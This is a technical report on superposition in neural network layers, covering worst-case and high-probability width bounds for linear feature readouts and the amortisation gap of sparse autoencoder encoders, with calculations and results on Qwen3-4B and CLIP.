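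Features can be represented linearly without a linear readout being able to recover them, though people often treat the two properties as the same. Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", since a neuron in the next layer can select such a feature in a single step. Suppose three features are represented by directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and only one feature is ever active. A decoder can recover the feature values exactly by checking which of the three lines the activation lies on, but a linear readout can't. The best linear probes are the feature directions themselves, scaled by 2/3, and they return 2/3 for a feature of value 1 and −1/3 for each of the two absent features. No other probes have a smaller maximum error, because the 3 × 3 matrix of overlaps between probes and directions has rank at most 2, and every such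 matrix differs from the identity by at least 1/3 in some entry.

For the general case, put the m probes into a matrix B of the same shape as A. The requirement is that

|(BᵀAx)ᵢ − xᵢ| < ε

for every feature i and every code x that has at most k nonzero entries, all of them between −1 and 1. The quantity of interest is the smallest d for which some pair of matrices A and B achieves this.

This requirement is strict, since a single bad combination of k features, or a single misread feature among a million, counts as failure. But both the feature directions and the probes can be chosen to suit the task best, so a lower bound on d applies to every possible layer, including any that training might produce. The tolerance ε has to be positive whenever m exceeds d, since BᵀA then has rank below m and cannot equal the identity. It also has to be at most 1, because with a larger ε a readout that always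 returned zero would pass.

### How much width is enough

Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log m is enough. They use each feature's own direction as its probe, so B = A, and assume that any two directions overlap by less than ε/k in absolute value. The readout of feature i is then xᵢ plus at most k interference terms. Each term is an overlap below ε/k times a value of at most 1, so the total interference is below ε.

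It remains to find m directions with such small overlaps, and random ones will do. Let every entry of A be +1/√d or −1/√d, decided by a coin flip. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, says that two such directions overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair fails is below m² exp(−dμ²/2). With μ = ε/k, this is less than 1 once

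d > 4k² log(m) / ε²,

using natural logarithms, and then at least one suitable set of directions exists.

Solved for the number of features, the formula allows about exp(dε²/4k²), which is exponential in the width d. Garg and colleagues present this as theoretical support for superposition. The guarantee is impressive for small k but shrinks quickly as k grows, because the exponent is divided by k². With 4,096 dimensions and ε = ½, the construction guarantees room for about nine million features if at most four are active at once. With five active features the guarantee drops to 28,000, and with ten it is worthless, at 13 features, which is far fewer than the number of dimensions.

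### Probes can point away from the features

Shi and colleagues point out that the Welch bound limits only one way of certifying a readout, so it does not establish the matching lower bound. It does not cover probes that differ from the feature directions, and these can do much better.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not at right angles. Suppose the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8). Using the happy direction itself as the probe for "happy" returns 0.6 for a text that is only about a cat. The probe (0, 1.25) instead returns 0 for the cat direction and 1 for the happy direction, and the probe (1, −0.75) returns 1 for cat and 0 for happy. Both readouts are exact even though the directions still overlap, because each probe only has to be at right angles to the other feature's direction.

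A more extreme version of the same trick starts with m nearly orthogonal directions cᵢ and adds two spare dimensions with unit vectors a* and b*. Feature i gets the direction cᵢ + 3a* and the probe cᵢ + 3b*. All feature directions then have a cosine of about 0.9 with one another, as do all the probes, while each feature's direction and its own probe have a cosine of only 0.1. Yet the overlap between probe i and direction j is exactly ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩, so the readout works as well as before. (This slightly simplifies the paper's construction, which takes a* and b* from the same nearly orthogonal set as the other directions.) High coherence among feature directions therefore doesn't prove that a linear readout will fail, because every probe may be orthogonal to the part they share.

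Such arrangements need long vectors. If directions and probes both have length at most γ, the cosine between a feature's direction and its probe is at least (1 − ε)/γ². If both have length 1 and ε is small, each feature's direction must nearly coincide with its probe, and the directions of different features must be nearly at right angles. Long probes also amplify error, which the noiseless model leaves out. Whatever part of the activation the sparse code doesn't explain reaches the readout multiplied by the probe's length.

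An SAE's decoder columns estimate the feature directions, and its encoder rows are the probes. Garg and colleagues mention some confusion among researchers about which set holds the "true" feature. On their account, each feature has both a direction and a probe.

### Why much less width fails

A lower bound must hold for every choice of probes, so the proof works with the matrix C = BᵀA, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the output of probe i when only feature j is active, at value 1. The rank of C is at most d. Activating one feature at a time shows that each diagonal entry is within ε of 1. Garg and colleagues then show that if d is too small, some probe picks up too much from k other features at once.

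They start from a theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003. A matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere is close to the identity, and the theorem says that its rank must be large. If the matrix has n rows and its off-diagonal entries are all below η, the rank is at least a constant times

log n / (η² log(1/η)),

provided η is between 1/√n and ½. Setting η to about ε/k produces the k² in the final result. So if d is smaller than this, C must contain an off-diagonal entry above ε/k.

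One such entry is not enough to break the readout, because a single interfering feature may contribute only slightly more than ε/k, and the allowed error is ε. The proof needs about k large entries in the same row. Garg and colleagues therefore apply the rank bound to every block of C formed by choosing r = m/(4k + 1) of the features. Each block also has rank at most d, and log r is not much smaller than log m, so each block must contain a large entry. This means any r features include two that interfere, where the probe of one picks up more than ε/k from the other.

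Consider a graph with a node for each feature and a line between any two that interfere. Among any r nodes, at least two are joined. By Turán's theorem, the graph with the fewest lines that satisfies this splits the nodes into r − 1 equal groups and joins every pair within each group. Our graph therefore has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry of C, and C has m rows, so some row has at least m/(2r) − ½ large entries, which equals 2k for the chosen r.

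This row belongs to a probe bᵢ that picks up more than ε/k, in one direction or the other, from 2k different features. By the pigeonhole principle, at least k of those contributions have the same sign. Set these k features to 1 and everything else to 0. Feature i is inactive, so its readout should be within ε of zero, but it is larger than k · ε/k = ε. Hence d must be at least of order

(k² / log k) · log(m/k),

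which is below the upper bound by a factor of roughly log k. The pigeonhole step isn't strictly necessary when features can be negative, since one could then choose signs that make all the contributions add up. Its benefit is that the bad input contains only zeros and ones, so the bound also holds for features that are never negative, like the entries of an SAE's code.

### Adding a bias and a ReLU

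An SAE encoder applies a bias and a nonlinearity after its linear map. These made a large difference in the toy model but make almost none in the worst case. Garg and colleagues consider features that are either 0 or 1, and require only that each feature i have a threshold tᵢ that its linear readout exceeds exactly when the feature is active, whichever other features are active. Even then, the required width is still of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

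The argument changes little. We can rescale each probe so that its own feature contributes 1. The threshold must then be below 1, because the feature must register when active alone, and at least 0, because it must not register on an empty input. If d is too small, the probe for some feature i again picks up interference from k other features, all of the same sign and each larger than about 1/k in magnitude. If the interference is positive, together they push the readout past the threshold when feature i is off. If it is negative, they cancel feature i's contribution when it is on.

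Adding a ReLU and a bias then doesn't help, because a ReLU can't reverse the order of its inputs. If ReLU(⟨wᵢ, y⟩ + bᵢ) is positive exactly when the feature is active, then ⟨wᵢ, y⟩ was already higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it. The ReLU helped in the toy model because errors were averaged over inputs. The ReLU decoder for an antipodal pair misreads only one combination, which rarely occurs, but a requirement that covers every pair of active features counts this as a failure at any p.

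Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, concludes from this result that standard SAE encoders remain in the linear regime. This follows for ReLU encoders under a worst-case standard. TopK encoders don't quite fit the theorem because their cut-off depends on the readouts of all the other features, so it varies from input to input.

### 920 dimensions against 20,000

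Barin-Pacela and colleagues obtained their two widths for the running example from the classical formula and from Garg and colleagues' lower bound. For nonlinear recovery they use

k log(m/k) = 100 × 9.21 ≈ 920,

and for linear recovery

(k² / log k) · log(m/k) = (10,000 / 4.61) × 9.21 = 20,000.

A layer of 4,096 dimensions lies between them, which suggests that it could hold features that sparse optimisation can read but a linear probe can't.

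Both formulas hold only up to a constant factor, which the calculation sets to 1, so neither number predicts a threshold. The first number, 920, would be 1,330 with a base-2 logarithm. Donoho and Tanner's constants for basis pursuit raised the 920 to about 1,330 for typical codes and 2,900 for every code.

The constant in the linear figure comes from Alon's theorem, and Garg and colleagues do not compute it. This constant also absorbs the dependence on the tolerance ε. Their proof gives a bound in which k is multiplied by (1 − ε)/ε, and for the same m and k this bound is about 55 times larger at ε = 0.1 than at ε = ½. The figure of 20,000 leaves out this dependence.

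The theorem also doesn't cover this example, because it requires ε to be greater than √5 · k^(3/2)/√m. For a million features with 100 active, that threshold is 2.24, and any tolerance above 1 is trivial. At ε = ½, the theorem would need more than 20 million features, or at most 36 active ones among a million. Garg and colleagues call the restriction inconsequential because they are mainly interested in k of order log m, which is about 14 for a million features. The version for 0-or-1 features states only the condition that k be below √m, but its proof uses the same rank bound on blocks of m/(4k + 1) features, so it needs about four million features when k is 100. The upper bound doesn't help here either, because at ε = ½ it gives 2.2 million dimensions, more than one for each feature.

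Still, the conclusion that 4,096 dimensions are too few is correct, and the counting argument behind the Welch bound is enough to prove it. Take any probes that meet the requirement and rescale each so that it picks up exactly 1 from its own feature. Activate that feature together with the k − 1 others that its probe picks up most strongly, choosing signs so that the errors add. The requirement then implies that these k − 1 overlaps sum to less than ε. All the weaker overlaps must be below ε/(k − 1), so if m is larger than k², the squared overlaps in each row of the table sum to less than mε²/(k − 1)². But a table of rank d with ones on its diagonal has squared entries summing to at least m²/d. Putting the two together gives

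d > m / (1 + mε²/(k − 1)²).

For a million features with 100 active and ε = ½, this is about 37,700 dimensions, nearly twice the published figure. It is still 9,700 as ε approaches 1, where returning zero would do almost as well. The same count adapted to thresholds on 0-or-1 features gives more than 9,600, so a 4,096-dimensional layer is too small even with a bias and a ReLU.

The same count implies that 4,096 dimensions can support at most 33 active features out of a million at ε = ½. The upper bound guarantees success for random directions only up to about four active features. With the same number of dimensions, basis pursuit recovers every code with up to about 150 active features.

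The two formulas are more useful for showing how the required width grows:

| Features, m | Active features, k | k log(m/k) | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 115 | 500 |
| 1 million | 100 | 920 | 20,000 |
| 10 million | 100 | 1,150 | 25,000 |
| 1 million | 200 | 1,700 | 64,000 |

Increasing the number of features tenfold raises both requirements by a quarter. Doubling the number of active features nearly doubles the first requirement and more than triples the second. The ratio between the columns is k/log k, so the advantage of a nonlinear decoder depends only on k, the number of features active at once.

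The quadratic growth also means that the difficulty of a linear readout that must handle every combination depends on k/√d, because k overlaps of about 1/√d can all add up. The difficulty of basis pursuit depends instead on m/d and k/d, so a wider layer with proportionally more features and more active features is equally hard. A layer of 4,096 dimensions with 100 active features has the same k/d as one of 16,384 dimensions with 400. At the Welch floor, the worst interference is about 1.6 in the narrower layer and 3.1 in the wider one, against a signal of 1. By this standard, larger models would be harder to read even if m/d and k/d stayed constant.

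How much this matters in practice depends on whether such combinations occur. The input that breaks the readout contains exactly the hundred features that one probe picks up most strongly, all with the least favourable signs. Those features are one of about 10⁴⁴² possible sets of that size. Vompa shows that a readout needs far less width if it only has to work on most inputs.

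## A linear readout that works for most inputs

Unlike the worst-case input that defeats the readout, an ordinary input has no connection to the accidental overlaps between directions. Vompa therefore fixes the set of active features before drawing the directions at random. It uses the simplest readout, which estimates each feature's value by the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction. The readout succeeds if all m estimates, for both active and inactive features, are within ε of the true values, and this must happen with probability at least 1 − δ.

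### Why most of the interference cancels

The earlier estimate of √(k/d) for the typical size of the interference also holds here. Every direction is uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, so each overlap is as likely to be positive as negative, and its average square is exactly 1/d. If the values are at most 1 in size, the interference is a sum of about k independent terms, each with variance at most 1/d, so its variance is at most k/d.

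A guarantee for a million readouts also needs to know how rare large deviations are. Vompa shows that the tails of each overlap are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance 1/d, in the sense that the average of exp(λ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩) is at most exp(λ²/2d) for every λ. These averages multiply for independent terms, which gives

P(|interference| ≥ ε) ≤ 2exp(−dε²/2k).

The chance that any of the m readouts fails is at most m times as large. Keeping it below δ requires

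d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ) / ε².

The width now grows in proportion to k, while the worst-case requirement of Garg and colleagues grows almost as k². The difference comes from the number of events that each guarantee has to cover. A guarantee for every set of k features would multiply the failure probability by the number of such sets, which adds roughly k ln(m/k) to the logarithm and gives the width a second factor of k.

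The theorem applies to one fixed set of active features and random directions, but a trained layer has fixed directions and receives many inputs. If the sets of active features arise independently of the directions, the theorem still implies that the failure rate, averaged over inputs and possible layers, is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, at most one layer in ten can fail on more than 10 percent of its inputs.

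### Twenty-six active features

In the running example of a million features, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is ln(200,000,000) ≈ 19.1, and the bound gives 2 × 19.1/0.25 ≈ 153 dimensions per active feature. A layer of 4,096 dimensions therefore supports 26 active features, and 100 active features need about 15,300 dimensions.

Better scaling in k is therefore not enough to make k = 100 feasible. The bound grows linearly in k rather than quadratically, but its constant of 153 cancels most of the saving at k = 100. The bound gives 15,300 dimensions there, and the counting argument for every combination gave a minimum of 37,700 at the same tolerance, only about two and a half times as many.

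Most of the constant comes from the tolerance ε. Halving ε would quadruple the 153 dimensions to 612, while a hundredfold lower failure probability would raise them only to 190, and ten times as many features only to 171.

Part of the constant comes from the proof's loose exponential bound on the Gaussian tail. Using the exact tail lowers the requirement from 153 to about 131 dimensions per active feature, which allows 31 active features in 4,096 dimensions, still far fewer than 100.

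### False positives and false negatives

An SAE's encoder has to detect which features are active as well as estimate their values. Interference causes a false positive when it lifts an inactive feature's readout above the threshold, and a false negative when it pushes an active feature's readout below it. If every readout is within ε of its true value, inactive features stay below ε and active features with value v stay above v − ε. A threshold is guaranteed to separate them only if v is more than 2ε. A tolerance of 0.5 is therefore barely enough for features that are 0 or 1. If some active features are only 0.2, the tolerance has to be 0.1, and the requirement rises to about 3,800 dimensions per active feature. With 4,096 dimensions, correct detection is then guaranteed for only one active feature at a time.

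(This is harsher than necessary when most of the active features are weak. The variance of the interference is really the sum of their squared values divided by d, and k/d is only its upper limit. What makes a weak feature hard to detect is the presence of strong ones.)

Vompa's bound treats false positives and false negatives separately before combining them. An inactive feature receives interference from k active features and an active one from k − 1, which is almost the same. But in the running example, 999,900 features can produce a false positive and only 100 can produce a false negative, so a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 is badly placed.

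With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, 100 of them active with value 1, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.156. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, and about 690 inactive features exceed it on a typical input. Raising the threshold to 0.72 reduces that number to about two, but the readout then misses about four of the 100 active features. The readout therefore still fails Vompa's test on practically every input, but identifying about 96 percent of the active features with about two false positives would be good enough for many purposes.

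Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, found exactly where perfect classification becomes possible for 0-or-1 features, random Gaussian directions and random sets of active features. As the problem grows, the best common threshold classifies every feature correctly with probability approaching 1 if d is above

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²,

and with probability approaching 0 if d is below it. The two square roots are the sizes, in standard deviations, of the largest deviations to expect among k active and m − k inactive features. The signal of 1 has to leave room for both. For 100 active features among a million, the formula gives about 6,900 dimensions.

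| Standard for the readout, with a million features | Active features in 4,096 dimensions | Width for 100 active features |
|---|---|---|
| All values within 0.5 for 99 percent of inputs, by Vompa's bound | 26 | 15,300 |
| The same, with the exact Gaussian tail | 31 | 13,100 |
| Every feature correctly classified for 99 percent of inputs, best threshold | about 46 | 9,200 |
| The threshold formula of Li and colleagues | about 62 | 6,900 |

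The second and third rows come from calculations that treat the interference as Gaussian. By the same calculation, the width in the last row would give perfect classification on about four inputs in five. All four widths exceed 4,096, whereas basis pursuit needs about 1,330 dimensions for a typical code with 100 active features.

Li and colleagues prove that below their threshold, the expected number of errors grows without limit for any probe that depends only on its own feature's direction. The theorem does not cover an SAE's encoder, which can adapt each probe to all the other directions as well. But with 244 random directions per dimension, adapting the probes would do little to close the gap, because the directions fill the space so evenly that the linear probes with the lowest average error are almost the same as the feature directions.

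### Noise uses the same budget

The part of an activation that the sparse code leaves out, e, adds ⟨aᵢ, e⟩ to the readout of feature i. Vompa handles this by dividing the tolerance. A fraction α of ε is reserved for noise and the rest for interference, which changes the required width to

d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ) / ((1 − α)²ε²),

where δ is now the failure probability allowed for interference alone. An even split quadruples the width to about 612 dimensions per active feature, so that 4,096 dimensions support only six. The half reserved for noise then tolerates Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.04 in each dimension. This sounds negligible, but across 4,096 dimensions its total squared length is about 6.6, roughly that of the six active features together.

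The split is wasteful, because it provides for noise and interference both reaching their limits at once and in the same direction. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s in each dimension, the two variances simply add, and the condition becomes

k/d + s² ≤ ε² / (2 ln(2m/δ)).

With s = 0.04, the condition allows 20 active features. A wider layer reduces interference but not noise of a fixed size per dimension, so in this example no width is enough once s exceeds about 0.08.

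### What the bound assumes

The strongest assumption is that the directions are random and independent. Trained networks often place related features close together, and related features tend to be active together. Suppose ten active features about Christmas each overlap by 0.1 with the direction for Easter, which is inactive. Together they add an interference of 1, as large as the signal Easter would produce if it were active. For independent random directions in 4,096 dimensions, even one overlap of 0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero.

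Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, randomise the inputs instead of the directions. The directions are given in advance and need only have low coherence and cover the activation space almost evenly. Each feature is active independently with probability p. A ReLU readout with a suitable bias then identifies the active features with high probability when their expected number is up to order d/log m, the same scaling as Vompa's. If recovery must work for every possible set of active features, they can guarantee it only for up to order √d active features, even with the best-spread directions. Their result gives some reassurance that the linear scaling doesn't depend on randomly drawn directions. It doesn't cover the Christmas example, because it still assumes that features fire independently.

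Vompa also assumes that the values are bounded and independent of the directions, though they may depend on one another in any way. The noise must have independent coordinates with mean zero and light tails, and it must also be independent of the directions. That is doubtful for the unexplained part of a language model's activations, which may consist largely of further features.

A network could also benefit from violating the assumption about values. If interference lowers the readout of an active feature from 1 to 0, the layer could write the feature at strength 2 so that it reads as 1. Vompa used gradient descent to find values that separate the readouts of active and inactive features as widely as possible, and these adjusted values outperformed an ordinary linear readout. Nobody has shown that language models do this.

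The simulations test the tail estimate more than they test these assumptions. Vompa ran 40,000 trials for every combination of 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 total features and 64 to 512 dimensions, with tolerances from 0.1 to 0.9, and repeated the comparison for other distributions. The Gaussian estimate of the failure rate stayed within the theoretical bound. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, however, the bound guarantees at most five active features in this range, so it gives no guarantee for most of the settings. The settings are also far smaller than a million features in 4,096 dimensions, and their feature directions were random rather than learned.

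### From reading features to rebuilding activations

Researchers can't check an SAE's readouts against a language model's true features, so they usually measure reconstruction instead. The following calculation, which is original to this report, connects the two in the simplest case, where the dictionary is correct, the encoder has selected exactly the k active features, and each of those features has value 1.

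Reading each value by inner product gives 1 + rᵢ, where the interference rᵢ has variance (k − 1)/d. The rebuilt activation is the sum of (1 + rᵢ)aᵢ, so it differs from y by the sum of rᵢaᵢ. Random directions are nearly at right angles, and the squared length of this error is therefore close to the sum of the rᵢ², which averages k(k − 1)/d. The activation itself has an average squared length of k. Dividing one by the other gives

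unexplained variance ≈ (k − 1)/d.

The remaining overlaps between directions increase the result by a fraction (k − 2)/d, which is small here. About 2.4 percent of the variance stays unexplained with 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, and 0.6 percent with 26.

Least squares on the same k features reproduces the activation exactly, because the activation is by construction a combination of those k directions. The unexplained 2.4 percent comes from reading each value separately, without accounting for the other active features.

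This result does not depend on m. The total number of features matters only for selection, which is the step where the calculation fails. Each active feature that the encoder misses leaves about 1/k of the variance unexplained, and adjusting the other values recovers little of it. In the example with the threshold at 0.72, four missed features and two false ones raise the unexplained variance from 2.4 to about 7 percent, and refitting the values by least squares lowers it only to about 4 percent. With the threshold at 0.5, the 690 false features all point slightly towards y, and together they overshoot it by so much that a reconstruction of zero would be more accurate.

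### Encoding in several steps

Vompa also built an SAE that revises its first answer. It is called IHT-SAE, after iterative hard thresholding, a standard compressed-sensing algorithm. A TopK encoder produces an initial code z. Each iteration computes what the code fails to explain, y − Dz, where D is the learned dictionary, and updates

z ← TopK(z + ηDᵀ(y − Dz)),

followed by a ReLU. The step sizes η are learned. This resembles ISTA, except that it keeps a fixed number of the largest entries instead of shrinking all of them. With no iterations it is an ordinary TopK SAE.

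The comparison method, MP-SAE, is based on matching pursuit. Like orthogonal matching pursuit, matching pursuit adds one feature at a time, but it does not refit the earlier ones. MP-SAE needs about one step per active feature, whereas IHT-SAE can revise many entries in each step.

Vompa first tested the encoders on synthetic data with 1,024 random directions in 128 dimensions and up to 49 active features. At that size, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the bound guarantees recovery of only one active feature. Iterative refinement still identified active features when there were too many for the one-step readout. Every active value was at least 0.1 before normalisation, because weaker features would be impossible to tell from interference. The SAEs also had to learn their dictionaries, so their scores reflect both better encoding and any improvement in the learned directions.

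The second test used real models: layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, and layer 5 of CLIP ViT-Base, a vision model trained to match images with captions. Qwen's inputs came from TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, and CLIP's were photographs of cats and dogs. Each SAE had four times as many latents (entries in its code) as its layer had dimensions, allowed 32 to be active, and was trained for 10,000 steps. The table gives averages over three training runs. R² is the fraction of variance explained, and the loss columns give the increase in the model's cross-entropy loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation.

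| Encoder | CLIP, R² | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, R² | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 0.7000 | 0.0558 | 0.9989 | 0.0996 |
| IHT, 4 iterations | 0.7509 | 0.0286 | 0.9989 | 0.0976 |
| IHT, 8 iterations | 0.7576 | 0.0226 | 0.9989 | 0.1252 |
| IHT, 16 iterations | 0.7584 | 0.0255 | 0.9988 | 0.1318 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.7623 | 0.0201 | 0.9990 | 0.0414 |

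On CLIP, four iterations reduce the unexplained variance from 30.0 to 24.9 percent, and matching pursuit reduces it to 23.8 percent. Better encoding, along with any changes it causes in the learned dictionary, removes about a fifth of the unexplained variance and more than half of the added loss. The one-step encoder is clearly part of the problem on this model, but most of the unexplained variance remains with every method.

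On Qwen3-4B, R² barely changes while the added loss varies threefold. Eight or sixteen iterations add more loss than a single step, while matching pursuit cuts the added loss by 58 percent. Vompa attributes this to the distribution of values. Matching pursuit works well when the values fall off steeply, because it can subtract a few very large values before they distort the recovery of the small ones. The codes it found for the language model contain such extreme outliers.

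### Why 0.999 and 0.70 do not compare densities

With 32 active latents, the SAE explains 99.9 percent of the variance on Qwen3-4B and 70 percent on CLIP, which might suggest that CLIP's features are more densely packed. If all k active features had equal values, the right 32 would explain a fraction 32/k of the variance. CLIP would then have about 46 active features in 768 dimensions, and Qwen3-4B would have at most about 32 in 2,560, so CLIP would have about five times as many per dimension.

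The conclusion does not hold when the values are unequal. For example, two layers could both have exactly 100 active features on every input, with each value 10 percent smaller than the next larger one in the first layer and 1.75 percent smaller in the second. Ignoring interference, the 32 largest values would account for 99.9 percent of the variance in the first layer and 70 percent in the second. The same k can therefore produce both of the scores in Vompa's table.

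Massive activations also inflate R² in language models. These are extremely large values that a few dimensions take at a few tokens, and they can concentrate most of the variance in a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, which hides their errors in other directions. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the variance outside it is approximately the reported unexplained fraction divided by 1 − w. On Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs left 0.04 percent of the total variance unexplained, but 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

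Delisle and Tan did not test Qwen3-4B. But if one direction held 99.63 percent of its variance, the 0.11 percent that the TopK SAE leaves unexplained would be 30 percent of the remaining variance, the same share that is unexplained in CLIP overall. This is quite possible, because the dominant direction in Qwen-2.5-7B holds about 99.9 percent. Such a direction in Qwen3-4B would also explain why the added loss can change so much while R² stays the same. A dominant direction can't be inflating CLIP's R² as much, because a well-reconstructed direction with more than 70 percent of the variance would have pushed R² above 0.70.

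Massive activations can also lower R². *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that the SAEs it examined on Qwen3-8B reconstruct these activations badly, and that at layers 6 to 15 fewer than one in a thousand tokens account for essentially all of the error. Such tokens can raise or lower R² depending on how well a particular SAE reconstructs them, but in either case R² does not measure how many features share the layer.

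The number of active features, k, also depends on the data as well as the model. TinyStories uses a small vocabulary and simple plots, so it probably activates far fewer of Qwen3-4B's features than ordinary text would. Even a correct count on those stories would be a poor guide to how many features are active in the layer in normal use.

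## Why a one-step encoder falls short of sparse recovery

In the calculation above, an encoder that selected exactly the right features still left 2.4 percent of the variance unexplained, because it used each feature's own direction as the probe to read it. A trained SAE can use other probes, so it might do better. But in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025, first posted in November 2024) prove that it can't recover the features perfectly, even where compressed sensing guarantees perfect recovery.

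Encoding with a trained function is usually called amortised inference, because training does the work once, whereas per-input inference repeats it for every activation. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's code is than the best code that per-input inference could find.

### Three features in a plane

The theorem concerns codes with at most k nonzero entries, where k is at least 2, and assumes that A satisfies the restricted isometry property and that d lies between k log(m/k) and m. Under those conditions, an SAE whose encoder is one linear map followed by an elementwise nonlinearity must have a nonzero amortisation gap.

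O'Neill and colleagues illustrate this with three features in two dimensions, at most two of them active. If no value is negative, the valid codes form three flat faces that meet at a corner, like two walls and the floor of a room. Multiplying by A flattens these faces into a plane. If the feature directions are 120 degrees apart, the faces become three sectors that cover the plane without overlapping, so every activation has exactly one valid code. The collisions described earlier for these directions needed a negative value or three active features. A decoder can find the sector that contains the activation and solve for the two values.

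A one-step encoder has to fold the plane back into a corner, but its linear map can only place the plane as a tilted flat sheet in three-dimensional space. The ReLU then replaces negative coordinates with zero, which moves the points onto the walls but not to the right places. With the feature directions as probes, the code (1, 1, 0) produces the readouts ½, ½ and −1, which the ReLU turns into (½, ½, 0). This identifies the right features but halves their values. The code (0.4, 1, 0) produces −0.1, 0.8 and −0.7, so the ReLU sets the first feature to zero even though it is active.

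No other probes can fix this. Let pᵢⱼ be the amount that feature j, at value 1, adds to the readout of feature i, and let bᵢ be the encoder's bias. Two inputs are enough for the argument:

- Feature i alone, at value 1, must give pᵢᵢ + bᵢ = 1.
- Features i and j together, both at value 1, must give pᵢᵢ + pᵢⱼ + bᵢ = 1, since a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged.

Subtracting one from the other gives pᵢⱼ = 0. If this holds for every pair, the m-by-m matrix of the pᵢⱼ is diagonal. Its diagonal entries can't be zero, because bᵢ must be zero or less for feature i to stay inactive on an empty input, so the matrix has rank m. But it is the product of the encoder's matrix and A, so its rank is at most d, like that of BᵀA for linear probes. This is a contradiction when m > d.

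In the plane it is easy to see what the encoder lacks. If y₁ is the coordinate of the activation along the first feature's direction and y₂ the coordinate at right angles to it, the correct value of the first feature is

x₁ = ReLU(y₁ + |y₂|/√3).

The absolute value is needed because the correction for interference depends on which of the other two features is active. A single linear map can't compute this correction, but |y₂| equals ReLU(y₂) + ReLU(−y₂), so an encoder with one hidden layer can return all three values exactly.

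### How much the theorem rules out

The compressed sensing assumptions guarantee that a better method exists, but the proof of impossibility requires only that m exceeds d and that any two features can be active together. The theorem therefore applies even to 4,097 features in 4,096 dimensions, where the gap can be tiny. If the directions are spread evenly and the probes are scaled appropriately, each readout is off by the sum of all active values divided by 4,097. With 100 features active at value 1, the error is 0.024. The theorem doesn't quantify the gap, and it doesn't distinguish this harmless case from a million features in the same layer.

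If features i and j never fire together, pᵢⱼ only has to be low enough for the ReLU to remove it, rather than exactly zero. A one-step encoder can therefore read 2d features exactly from d dimensions if they form antipodal pairs whose members never fire together. Mutually exclusive features, such as "this text is in French" and "this text is in Japanese", come close to meeting this condition.

The proof also assumes that the encoder must return exact values. If the features for the same three directions in the plane can only be 0 or 1, and at most two are active, the readout is at least ½ for an active feature and at most 0 for an inactive one. A step function with its threshold at ¼ therefore recovers every such code correctly. For larger problems, thresholding no longer avoids the limit in the worst case, as the threshold version of Garg and colleagues' theorem showed.

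With noise, a one-step encoder falls short even on small problems. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, consider independent 0-or-1 features with Gaussian noise, where the encoder must compute the probability that feature i, with direction aᵢ, is active given the activation y. They prove that no single projection followed by a scalar function gives the right probability for every activation if some other feature's direction is neither orthogonal nor parallel to aᵢ. With two features, the inner product of y with aᵢ includes interference from feature j. How much to deduct depends on how likely feature j is, which in turn depends on the inner product of y with aⱼ, and a single projection can't supply both inner products. This result also rules out only exact answers, so it applies even to an overlap of 0.0001, where the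 loss would be negligible.

Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019) proved that autoencoders with a single ReLU or threshold layer can recover sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues explain why these older results don't contradict the new theorem. The older results are local, meaning they assume that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. They also assume random codes and accept approximate recovery, or recovery with high probability, whereas the new theorem requires exact recovery of every k-sparse code. An encoder can therefore satisfy the older theorems while failing on rare inputs and being slightly wrong on the rest. Vompa's bound for most inputs is a guarantee of the same kind.

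### The mean correlation coefficient

The size of the gap has to come from experiments. Measuring it requires comparing a learned code with the true one, and the learned features come in no particular order. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) handles this by first computing the correlation cᵢⱼ between every true feature i and every learned feature j over many inputs. It then pairs the features off one to one, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total, and averages the absolute correlations over the n pairs:

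MCC = (1/n) Σ |cᵢⱼ|.

A score of 1 means every learned feature perfectly tracks the feature it is paired with. Applying the same formula to directions instead of activations measures dictionary quality.

Correlations ignore scale, so the score of the encoder in the plane that returned (½, ½, 0) for (1, 1, 0) doesn't drop if it halves every value consistently. The score also weights rare and common features equally. Its floor is above zero because even random directions, in eight dimensions for example, can be matched with sizeable correlations.

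### Testing encoders on synthetic codes

O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 features active and their values drawn from a normal distribution. This problem is hard even for a good decoder, because k/d is 0.375, just below the 0.385 at which basis pursuit stops working for signed codes with d = m/2. The transition from success to failure is also gradual in a problem this small, so any practical method will fail on some inputs.

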